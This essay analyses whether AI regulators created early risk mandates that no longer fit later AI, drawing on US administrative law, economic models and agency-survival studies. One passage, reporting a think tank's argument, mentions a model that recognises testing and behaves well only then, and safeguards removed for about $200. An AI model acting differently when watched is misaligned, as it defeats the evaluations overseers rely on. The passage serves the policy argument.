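# The risk that early AI institutions get mandates unsuited to later AI

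## What an early mandate fixes, and who can change it

A regulator is a public body that writes and enforces rules for an industry or a technology. Its mandate legally defines what it covers, its powers, its goals and the methods it must use. Several governments have set up bodies to oversee artificial intelligence, or are debating whether to. A regulator takes years to build, which is a reason to start before the technology becomes dangerous. But the people who write the mandate can only describe the technology they know. If AI changes faster than the law, a fully staffed regulator may end up with legal power over the wrong things.

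Lead time is the time between the decision to create an institution and the day it can do its job. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got its founding statute in July 2010 and opened a year later. Its main rule on mortgage lending took effect only in January 2014, even though home loans were already well understood. Revision time is the time between when a mandate stops fitting and when somebody corrects it. Starting early allows for lead time but also makes it more likely that the mandate will need revising, so the case for starting early depends a good deal on how long revision takes.

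At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan asked the lawyer challenging the government to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill. She said the bill would have gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject.

In 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered typed questions with text. By late 2026 the leading systems also work as agents that plan how to reach a goal, run other software, write and test code, and continue for long stretches with little supervision. A law written in 2023 to control what chatbots say would not cover most of what can go wrong when an agent has access to somebody's files or bank account.

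Some AI laws classify models only by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. In 2023 developers improved their models mainly by using more training compute, but they have since found that a finished model often does better if it calculates for longer before it answers. The laws don't account for improvements that come from this extra inference compute, the calculation a finished model performs each time somebody uses it.

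### The parts of a mandate

A mandate can fix four things, and a legislature may define one of them exactly and leave the rest vague. The object is what the rules apply to, which for AI might be a model, a company that trains models, or a use such as screening job applicants. The jurisdiction is the set of activities, firms or products the regulator has legal power over. The US communications regulator, the FCC, has wide power over a "telecommunications service" but little over an "information service". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) recounts the history of that boundary. The method of control is what the regulator may demand, such as a licence, a test or a disclosure. US food law, for instance, requires approval of a new additive before anyone sells it. The goal is what the regulation is meant to achieve. For the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, it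 includes preventing "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

That phrase dates from 1938, and Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, points out that it already gives the FTC some authority over deceptive advertising that uses AI. A goal can stay relevant longer than most descriptions of a machine, but a legislature that fixes only a broad goal leaves open what the regulator may do to a particular company. When the company sues, a judge decides, so the flexibility of a mandate depends heavily on how much room judges leave the regulator.

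### Freezing, ratcheting and drifting

Political scientists call it lock-in when an early choice in a mandate stays in force even though people know of a better one, because changing it would take too much money or effort or because somebody can block the change.

A mandate ratchets when officials readily add requirements but seldom remove them. Together, the requirements can become a serious burden even if each one is reasonable.

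Drift is harder to notice, because the text stays the same while changes in the world alter its effect. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) mentions a ban on approving any food additive that can "induce cancer". Scientists later found at least a minimal cancer risk in many popular additives, so the ban came to threaten far more products. Drift can also loosen a rule, when businesses move into activities that the text does not mention.

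It matters which of these happened in a given case, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Giving an agency more freedom to write rules helps against a freeze but may well speed up a ratchet. Nuclear licensing, telephone law, financial supervision and genetic engineering differ in which of these happened.

### How a US agency's powers change

Only Congress can rewrite the mandate. It can change any part by passing a new statute, which needs a majority in both chambers and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In 2014, Freeman and Spence observed that Congress had not passed a major environmental statute in nearly a quarter of a century. They blamed polarisation and expected it to last. Agencies meanwhile had to apply old statutes to new problems. Some expanded their jurisdiction and others deliberately narrowed it, taking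 into account how the courts and their political overseers might respond.

Rules come next in speed. An agency issues them under delegated authority, which is power from the legislature to set or change requirements without a new statute. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal and the legal authority for it, takes public comments, publishes a final version, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, or 60 for a major rule.

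Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary widely. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 401 days from first notice to final rule and treats the slow cases as outliers. An older GAO review of 16 rules found an average of about four years, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. The slower figures are probably the better guide for AI, because a first rule on the most capable models would be unusually complicated and contentious. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports an average of over four years for rules that began with an advance notice, a preliminary step that may signal this kind of rule.

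An agency can act faster by skipping the proposal stage when it has good cause, such as an emergency, and GAO counted 55 major rules that agencies issued quickly in response to COVID-19. This favours creating agencies early, since only an agency that already exists and has the necessary power can use the exception. Congress can cancel a recent rule by joint resolution, after which the agency may not issue a substantially similar one without a new statute. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 15 such repeals took 48 days on average.

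Guidance is quicker to issue because the notice-and-comment procedure does not apply to it. In guidance, an agency states how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. For example, an agency could announce within weeks that it reads an existing rule on automated advice to cover AI agents. It could not create new legal duties that way, and its next head could withdraw the announcement just as quickly.

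A court ruling can change an agency's powers in a day, but the lawsuit that leads to it may take a year or more, and neither Congress nor the agency controls the result.

### What the courts allow

For forty years, US judges gave agencies considerable latitude in interpreting statutes, a practice called judicial deference. The leading case, *Chevron* (1984), concerned whether "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act could mean a whole factory or had to mean each polluting device inside it. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question and, if so, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. Bullock gives the example of the Department of Energy, which had power to regulate "small electric motors" and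 set standards for motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards.

Deference also let an agency change its reading of a statute without going back to Congress. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the single best reading themselves, and the majority held that "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment". A fixed meaning can still cover things nobody foresaw, as "vehicle" covers an electric car, but courts no longer defer to the agency on whether it does. In her dissent, Justice Kagan listed rules for AI development among the questions she expected judges to take over.

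The majority argued that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting and give nobody any power, and that deference had let agencies change course without permission. The complaint about changing course looks overstated. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack examined two decades of rulings from the appeals court in Washington and found that agencies rarely reversed an interpretation once the court had upheld it.

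Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still deliberately give agencies discretion. It can tell an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate", and a judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave reasons. In an example from the lawyer in the fishing case, a statute lets an agency pick red, blue or green. The agency chooses the colour, but a judge decides whether pink counts as red. Bullock suggests that an AI statute could let the Department of Commerce define "frontier model". One of the lawyers in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* says that a general power to make rules may not be enough, and that the grant has to include some discretion.

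Early results fit that advice. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) reviewed 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, compared with 71% in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a study of 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013. They won 16 of the 18 cases in which the judge found that Congress had delegated discretion, and 4 of the 19 in which the judge thought the text unambiguous. The numbers are small, and a judge who finds discretion in a statute has already largely decided to uphold the agency.

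*Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, finds no consistent link between the deference doctrine in force and how often agencies won. The doctrine may still affect what agencies do. As the article acknowledges, they may write bolder rules when they expect deference, so the win rate could stay level while the rules changed. A regulator could also have a high win rate because it was too timid to apply its old mandate to a new technology.

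The major questions doctrine separately requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance. Judges are most suspicious when an agency finds "an unheralded power" in an old statute, a phrase the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) quotes from earlier rulings. The doctrine could make it harder for an existing agency to regulate advanced AI under existing law.

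It is unclear how much force the major questions doctrine still has. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Ronald Levin concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Either way, a new statute that explicitly grants a power would be safer than an old one.

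Explicit grants of discretion have their own drawback, which grew in June 2026 when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the same now likely holds for dozens of similar commissions, though not for the Federal Reserve. In practice, discretion that Congress gives to such a body is discretion for whoever is president. A flexible mandate can also become locked in because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted, Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take that discretion back, since a president would probably veto the bill.

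### Delegated acts and treaties

In the European Union, a law can authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt delegated acts. These supplement or amend "non-essential" elements of the law, such as a technical annex or a numerical threshold. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated act within a set period or revoke the power altogether. This gives the Commission more power to change a law than a US agency has, because an agency's rules cannot amend the statute. Only new legislation can change an EU law's essential elements.

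Treaties are usually slow to amend. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, and it often takes effect only after a large share of the treaty's parties have ratified it. In July 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed to extend it to cover nuclear plants and material in domestic use. The amendment did not come into force until May 2016, and the old text still governs parties that have not ratified it.

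## The case for waiting and the case for building early

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described the basic problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its effects to say where it should go. By the time they know the effects, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Later the damage was obvious, but so much else had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing other technologies too.

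Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He meant decisions where people can find a mistake quickly, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other cases. A regulator has some of these features too. It takes years to build, a country usually has only one for a given job, and companies arrange their staff and paperwork around it. By Collingridge's test, creating a regulator is a risky way to control a new technology unless its mandate is easy to amend.

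He admitted that this kind of flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell early how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, since nobody knew they would matter. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might turn out to be trivial, and when time is short a less flexible course can be more reasonable. But Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car.

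Experience since 1980 has been less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what it emits. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article warns that regulating late works only if the damage isn't sudden or permanent. It puts AI among the harder cases because the term covers many different activities, so a law aimed at "AI" can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

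The right time to act may therefore differ from one AI risk to another. Legislators understand fraud well enough to write rules now for AI agents that commit it, but they have much less evidence to guide rules for a system that escapes its developer's control.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody is sure how much people will later value it in its natural state. The owner can't undo development, but can leave the land alone this year and still develop it next year. So if the owner expects to learn more, a small expected profit isn't a good enough reason to build now. Claude Henry independently reached much the same conclusion that year. Waiting has option value only if the new information could change the decision.

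Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute applies the idea to AI laws in *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, a January 2025 column in The Dispatch. US states had 444 AI bills pending that month. Rinehart argues that regulators who wait can act later with better information, and that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination law covers much of AI in the meantime.

Option value is a better argument for delaying a rule than for delaying the agency that would write it. The argument works when an agency already has the staff and powers it needs, but much less well when a government has no suitable agency. If a regulator takes five years to build, a government that waits a year to start gives up a year of protection later on, so waiting doesn't keep its options open.

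The cost of preventing harm and the harm itself can both be irreversible. Robert Pindyck brought this idea into the economics of environmental policy, and *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) builds on it. A factory that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution is dangerous and stays in the environment, nobody can undo the harm, which is a reason to act early. We can't tell from theory alone which reason is stronger. In a climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

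A bad AI law can last for decades, but a legislature can repeal it, whereas nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* mentions one such case, Meta's LLaMA.

### Formal models of AI regulation

Several economists have modelled when to regulate a technology like AI, and their answers depend largely on how people learn about its dangers. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) summarises some of this work. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that if researchers can learn about the harms in a laboratory, regulators should hold the industry back until that research is done. Joshua Gans assumed that people learn mainly by using the technology. In that case it can be best to let the industry grow despite the risk, or even to speed it up so that any harms appear sooner.

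In these models, "waiting" means that the industry waits, not that governments wait to build institutions. Somebody has to make the industry wait, so a model that recommends caution about the technology is an argument for having a regulator early.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also gain more than society if the technology turns out well, or lose less if it turns out badly. The regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and all the ways its gains and losses might differ from society's.

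That policy caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as it learns. If the company scales up more slowly than the cap allows, society is no worse off by the regulator's own standard. Of the policies with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

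The result is a good argument for rules with a numerical cap that a regulator can keep adjusting. But the model assumes that the regulator exists from the first period and can reset the cap every period, with no delay from Congress or lawsuits. It shows how to use a flexible regulator once there is one, so it doesn't help decide how early to create it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies decide when to install AI systems, which, like mandates, may soon be out of date. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also gives companies more reason to delay a purchase they can't reverse. But if a company can build the system from parts that are easy enough to replace, installing it at once beats both waiting and running a pilot. A mandate with replaceable definitions might have the same advantage. The comparison is loose, because a company can replace its own software whenever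 it likes, while an agency that replaces a definition may have to defend the new one in court.

### Aiming at a moving technology

One objection to a single international body for AI, Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), is that such bodies take a long time to set up. By their count, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Talks on AI could be especially slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

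A central body may also be brittle, because the features that keep it stable can stop it adapting to problems outside its original mission. If it survives without doing much good, it can block a better one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that locking in a poor structure could be worse than having many uncoordinated bodies. Two points weaken this as a case for delay. If negotiations take a decade, that is a reason to begin them early, and Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends much more on how a body is designed than on whether it is central.

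In *A Moving Target*, Leicht is more worried about what a law applies to. Writing just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, Leicht welcomes the vote but argues that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. The drafters of the EU's AI Act concentrated on finished products, and then general-purpose models became the main concern. They added rules for those models, with a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Developers then shifted towards inference compute, the computation used to run a model, which that threshold doesn't count. Leicht isn't sure whether a law should cover models, finished systems or the companies that make them.

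Leicht also concedes that if governments wait until AI visibly affects jobs or safety, it could be too late, because a fairly small gain in ability might have very large consequences. In the meantime, Leicht supports transparency rules and building up the government's own expertise. Leicht's doubts are therefore mainly about deciding too soon what to control and how, and hardly apply to hiring staff who understand the technology.

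Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, go further and suggest that doing nothing may be best. They think legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and the people who handle compliance acquire an interest in keeping them. Mistakes also spread. California's furniture flammability rule became in effect a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants ended up almost everywhere.

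Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. A court can ask whether a product was defective or a user was careless without first defining AI, and lawsuits bring out facts about what went wrong. That seems sensible for ordinary injuries. But courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, and they mostly award money, which helps little if the harm is permanent or too large for any company to pay for. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

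The claim that haste is a more common mistake than delay rests on examples rather than a count of cases. There are also examples of harmful delay, such as the slow regulation of leaded petrol.

### Why delay can be worse

Supporters of an early regulator need only show that a regulator takes years to build and that danger could arrive with less warning than that. They can make this case without predicting what AI will look like.

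The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives several reasons why the warning might be short. Testers can miss a dangerous ability before release, and users can add one afterwards by training the model further or connecting it to other tools. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A capable model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. The think tank concludes that governments should step in before companies develop such systems. To do that, a legislature would have to define which systems are too dangerous to build, and Leicht's essay gives good reasons to expect such a definition to go out of date.

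Regulation may also be easier while only a few companies can build the most powerful systems, because a regulator can concentrate on them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls this period a possible "governance window", which closes as ordinary people gain access to models that are nearly as good. A mandate written for those few companies would fit badly after the window closed, so a regulator that used the window would also need to plan to revise its mandate.

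To my mind the hardest argument for advocates of waiting to answer is about politics.

Callander describes regulation as a race between a government learning what to do and an industry learning to resist it. People find out about AI's effects mostly by using it, so the industry has to grow before anyone knows the right rule. As it grows, it gains money, employees and public sympathy, which it can turn into political influence. Cryptocurrency companies, for example, became the largest political donors of the 2024 US election cycle. By the time a government knows what the rule should be, it may no longer have the power to impose it.

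Callander suggests giving authority to a specialised agency early, and asks how finance might have differed if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s. Once an AI agency existed, the US Senate's supermajority rule would make it hard for the AI industry to get the agency's powers reduced, but equally hard for anyone to correct a mandate that no longer fitted. The agency would also be less independent than Callander assumed in 2025, before the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissing commissioners.

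The industry's political power is also a problem for an early regulator. Companies that do well under a badly fitting mandate will defend it, and they will get better at defending it every year. Their growth strengthens the case for building early, but it may also make the mandate take longer to revise.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose serious danger from AI begins four years from now and a regulator takes five years to build. Each year of danger without a regulator causes 20 units of harm. If the legislature writes the mandate now, the mandate has an even chance of not fitting later AI. A mandate that doesn't fit causes 10 units of harm a year, through wasted work and blocked products, until somebody corrects it. If the legislature waits three years, it will know for certain what form the mandate should take.

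A regulator started now opens in five years, one year after the danger begins, and that unprotected year causes 20 units of harm. Its mandate may also be mismatched, which adds an expected 5 units for each year from opening until the mandate is revised. If revision takes R years, the expected harm from starting now is 20 + 5R. A regulator started three years from now opens after four unprotected years, which cause 80 units of harm. The two choices are equal when R is 12.

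That assumes a mismatched regulator still protects people. If it gives no protection until somebody corrects it, each mismatched year costs 30 instead of 10. Starting now would then cost 20 + 15R, and the two choices would cost the same when R is 4.

| Revision time | Start now, mismatched body still protects | Start now, mismatched body gives no protection | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30 | 50 | 80 |
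| 4 years | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 years | 60 | 140 | 80 |
| 12 years | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 25 years | 145 | 395 | 80 |

Lead time doesn't affect the comparison because it delays both regulators equally. But lead time and the date of the danger both affect whether the regulator will be late. If the danger were ten years away, a regulator started three years from now would still open in time. Waiting would then do no harm, so the legislature should wait.

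The example favors waiting by assuming that three years of study would reveal the right mandate for certain, which they probably would not. If the study only cut the chance of a mismatch from one half to one quarter, the break-even revision times would double to 24 and 8 years. The example also ignores the protection that existing agencies and courts would give in the meantime, which would make an unprotected year less harmful and strengthen the case for waiting. It leaves out discounting, permanent catastrophe, and anything useful the early regulator might learn from experience. A small chance of a permanent catastrophe in each unprotected year could outweigh everything else in the table.

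Even so, the choice between starting now and waiting depends largely on how long it takes to revise a mandate. If the agency notices the mismatch promptly and can correct it through its own rules, which often takes one to four years, starting now is usually better, though in the harsher version a four-year revision makes it no better or worse than waiting. If the correction needs a new statute, it could take decades, as in environmental law, and at 25 years waiting is much better in both versions. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about when to start, because some expect an agency to be able to fix the mistakes while others expect to need Congress.

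A government could also start hiring staff and building test facilities now, and decide later exactly what the law covers. If it could settle the mandate in year three without delaying the opening, the cost in the example would fall to 20. It is uncertain how much of the work can go ahead without a settled mandate, since people need to know roughly what they are preparing to regulate.

We can't get the real numbers from theory, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on one that nobody knows, the productivity of safety research. In the paper's model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. It has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be. In the main scenario, the final AI model would pose about 57 times the risk that the ceiling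 allows if it had no protection. Even if the developer put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline to bring the risk down to the ceiling.

The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. That assumption is based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the real figure. The date of the danger, the harm from a year without protection, and the chance that a mandate written today will suit later AI are also guesses. Lead time and revision time are easier to study because there are records of both from older regulators.

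## Why first designs last, and how often they do

A bill to revise a US agency's mandate can fail in the House, in the Senate or by presidential veto, and a Senate minority can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 of the 100 votes. Political scientists call these obstacles veto points. Opponents can keep the existing mandate by stopping the bill at any one of them, so supporters have to get it past all of them before the two-year Congress ends.

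An old mandate can survive even if almost nobody likes it. Suppose most legislators agree that a law's definition of an AI model is out of date, but some want a wider definition, some want a narrower one, and the rest want to regulate companies instead. The old definition stays if none of these alternatives has a majority.

If veto points are the main reason that mandates last, agencies should be most at risk when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. An agency that a president created by order should also be easier to abolish than one that Congress created by statute.

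### Protection against the next government

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that hardly anyone involved in creating an agency is mainly trying to design one that works well, and that founders often make it rigid on purpose. The groups that get an agency created know they will eventually lose power, and that their successors could use the agency's discretion against them. So they write detailed instructions and procedures into the statute, or put the agency under commissioners with fixed terms. This makes the agency clumsier but limits what the next government can do with it. The agency's opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions in return for letting the bill pass, and they ask for features that will make the agency slow or weak.

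Moe's theory implies that political uncertainty makes a flexible AI mandate harder to get. Drafters ought to leave the agency more discretion the less they know about future AI, but they will want to spell out its duties in more detail if they are less sure of winning the next election. The theory also implies that agencies with this kind of protection should outlive those without it.

### Investments in the old rules

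Paul Pierson explained why institutions persist with an idea from economics called increasing returns, in which a choice becomes more attractive the longer people have followed it. Suppose an AI regulator requires one particular safety test. Companies spend money setting it up, which they can't recover by switching to another test, and their engineers get better at running it. Insurers and courts start to rely on the results. Because everybody expects the test to stay, new companies prepare for it too. Ten years later, a rival test has to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing all of this. Pierson called this path dependence, meaning that early choices, even fairly accidental ones, narrow the later options. If he is right, a mandate is easiest to correct in its first few years.

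An early mandate can also shape the technology it governs. Callander expects the first successful AI companies to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later companies then have a reason to copy that approach, so that nobody can use the standards against them. A mandate might therefore seem to fit AI well for years partly because it has discouraged companies from trying other approaches.

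An agency's staff also build their work around its rules. An agency that approves products by reviewing their designs hires people who can review designs. These people write the manuals, train their successors and tend to judge a new product by what their method can measure. I expect such an agency to update a number within its method readily, but to be slow to ask whether the method still suits the product.

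Abolishing the agency may not solve this, because its staff often move to other government jobs. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow the staff of agencies that Congress had closed after widespread complaints of failure. Most kept working for the government at much the same pay. Libgober's case studies suggest that staff do best when their skills are hard to find elsewhere, and people who know how to test advanced AI are likely to have such skills.

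### How institutions change anyway

Because these theories explain persistence so well, they make change hard to explain. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen replied in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that institutions change a great deal between crises, but gradually, and often while the founding text stays in place.

One way a mandate can change is by layering, which means adding new rules on top of old ones without removing any. EU legislators did this when they added rules for general-purpose models to a law about finished products. A new layer is easier to pass than a replacement because nobody has to give up a rule they value. But a mandate that changes this way can easily keep growing without ever being cut back.

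Conversion means using an existing rule or institution for a purpose its makers did not intend. West African governments founded the economic community ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies. It achieved little on trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. According to *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018), many people now regard its peacekeeping organisation as the most effective in Africa.

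Policies can drift without anybody acting. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while inflation cut what it could buy by about a third.

Jacob Hacker, who studied American social policy, argued that the kind of change depends on how hard it is to amend the formal rules and how much freedom officials have in applying them. When amendment is hard, drift is likely if officials have little freedom, but officials with plenty of freedom can convert the rules to new uses. Layering is more likely when legislators can still pass additions but officials have little freedom in applying the existing text.

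Hacker also noticed that some people want drift. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme can let it decay by blocking every update. Similarly, a company that benefits from an outdated definition of AI needs allies at only one veto point to keep it. By Hacker's reasoning, *Loper Bright* should cause more drift where a statute doesn't expressly give the agency discretion, because the decision left agencies less freedom to stretch old statutes without making it easier for Congress to amend them.

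### Counting dead agencies

In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman tried to measure how long agencies last. He listed the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. Of about 175 agencies, 27 (15%) no longer existed. His book became the best-known evidence that agencies rarely disappear.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found far more terminations. He used the US government's official manual to track agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997, although the article gives 62%.

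Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered an agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation. It rose most, by 236%, when one party controlled both branches at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. These results fit the theory of veto points well.

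Lewis's evidence is less reassuring about whether governments will abolish agencies whose mandates no longer fit, because Lewis measured political change rather than fit. In Britain, ministers between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close executive agencies that missed their targets than those that met them.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tested whether protective design prolongs an agency's life. It followed 63 bodies that the US government set up between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. Bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the rest. Bodies headed by a board or commission lasted 34 years on average, against 24 for the rest. These averages count the survivors' years only up to 2007.

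This gives some support to Moe's theory, but Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design changed as the bodies aged. They concluded that the ability to adapt mattered as much as clever design. Political revenge doesn't explain most of the closures, since a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of the bodies that ended. Some had finished their work. Depression relief organisations lasted only eight years on average.

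Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell counted programmes instead of agencies, covering every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that their main result was that a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing into something else in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, that comes to between a third and two-fifths of programmes.

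Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so its risk of being closed should rise with age for a while before it falls. They also expect fewer closures when the budget deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money.

Supporters outside government also help agencies survive. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment and the agencies that regulated airlines and railways, but failed to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts* (2012) attributes the difference partly to the arts agency's active network of supporters. This fits Pierson's account, because people who have built their work around an agency have a reason to defend it.

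### International organisations

Many international organisations close, although one might expect them to last even longer than national agencies because treaties need the consent of many governments. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) examined 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Their average age at death was 23 years, and about a fifth had died within a decade of their founding.

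Organisations with worldwide membership or a broad range of functions survived better than regional or narrow ones, probably because they could shift their work when conditions changed. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than other types. When they did die, governments often replaced them with new organisations with similar mandates. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that the old organisations needed restructuring that the normal amendment process couldn't deliver. If so, governments sometimes escape lock-in by starting again, but they then have to go through another period of lead time.

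Organisations can also last without doing much. Gray classified international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52% alive, 38% "zombies" and 10% dead. Gray counts an organisation as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its goals, as a zombie if it keeps its offices open and holds some meetings but achieves little, and as dead if it has no visible activity. Gray thinks the difference depends largely on whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them make decisions.

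### Why the counts disagree

The yearly rates below make the American studies easier to compare. The rates for Lewis and for Boin and colleagues are the number of deaths divided by the bodies' combined years of existence. The rate for Kaufman is the constant yearly risk that would produce his result over 50 years.

| Study | What it followed | Share that ended | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
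| Kaufman | About 175 US agencies that existed in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | US domestic programmes established 1971–2003 | Not comparable | 4–5% in the first decade, including major changes |

Kaufman's result is the outlier, mainly because of how he chose his agencies. An agency created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither of his lists, and more than half of the New Deal bodies had lives about that short. The agencies he followed had already survived until 1923, so many were past the years when they were most likely to be closed. He also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

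The studies also define an agency's death differently. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into another department. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as deaths. Libgober points out that under a looser definition of survival, closer to Kaufman's, the same history would show much more continuity.

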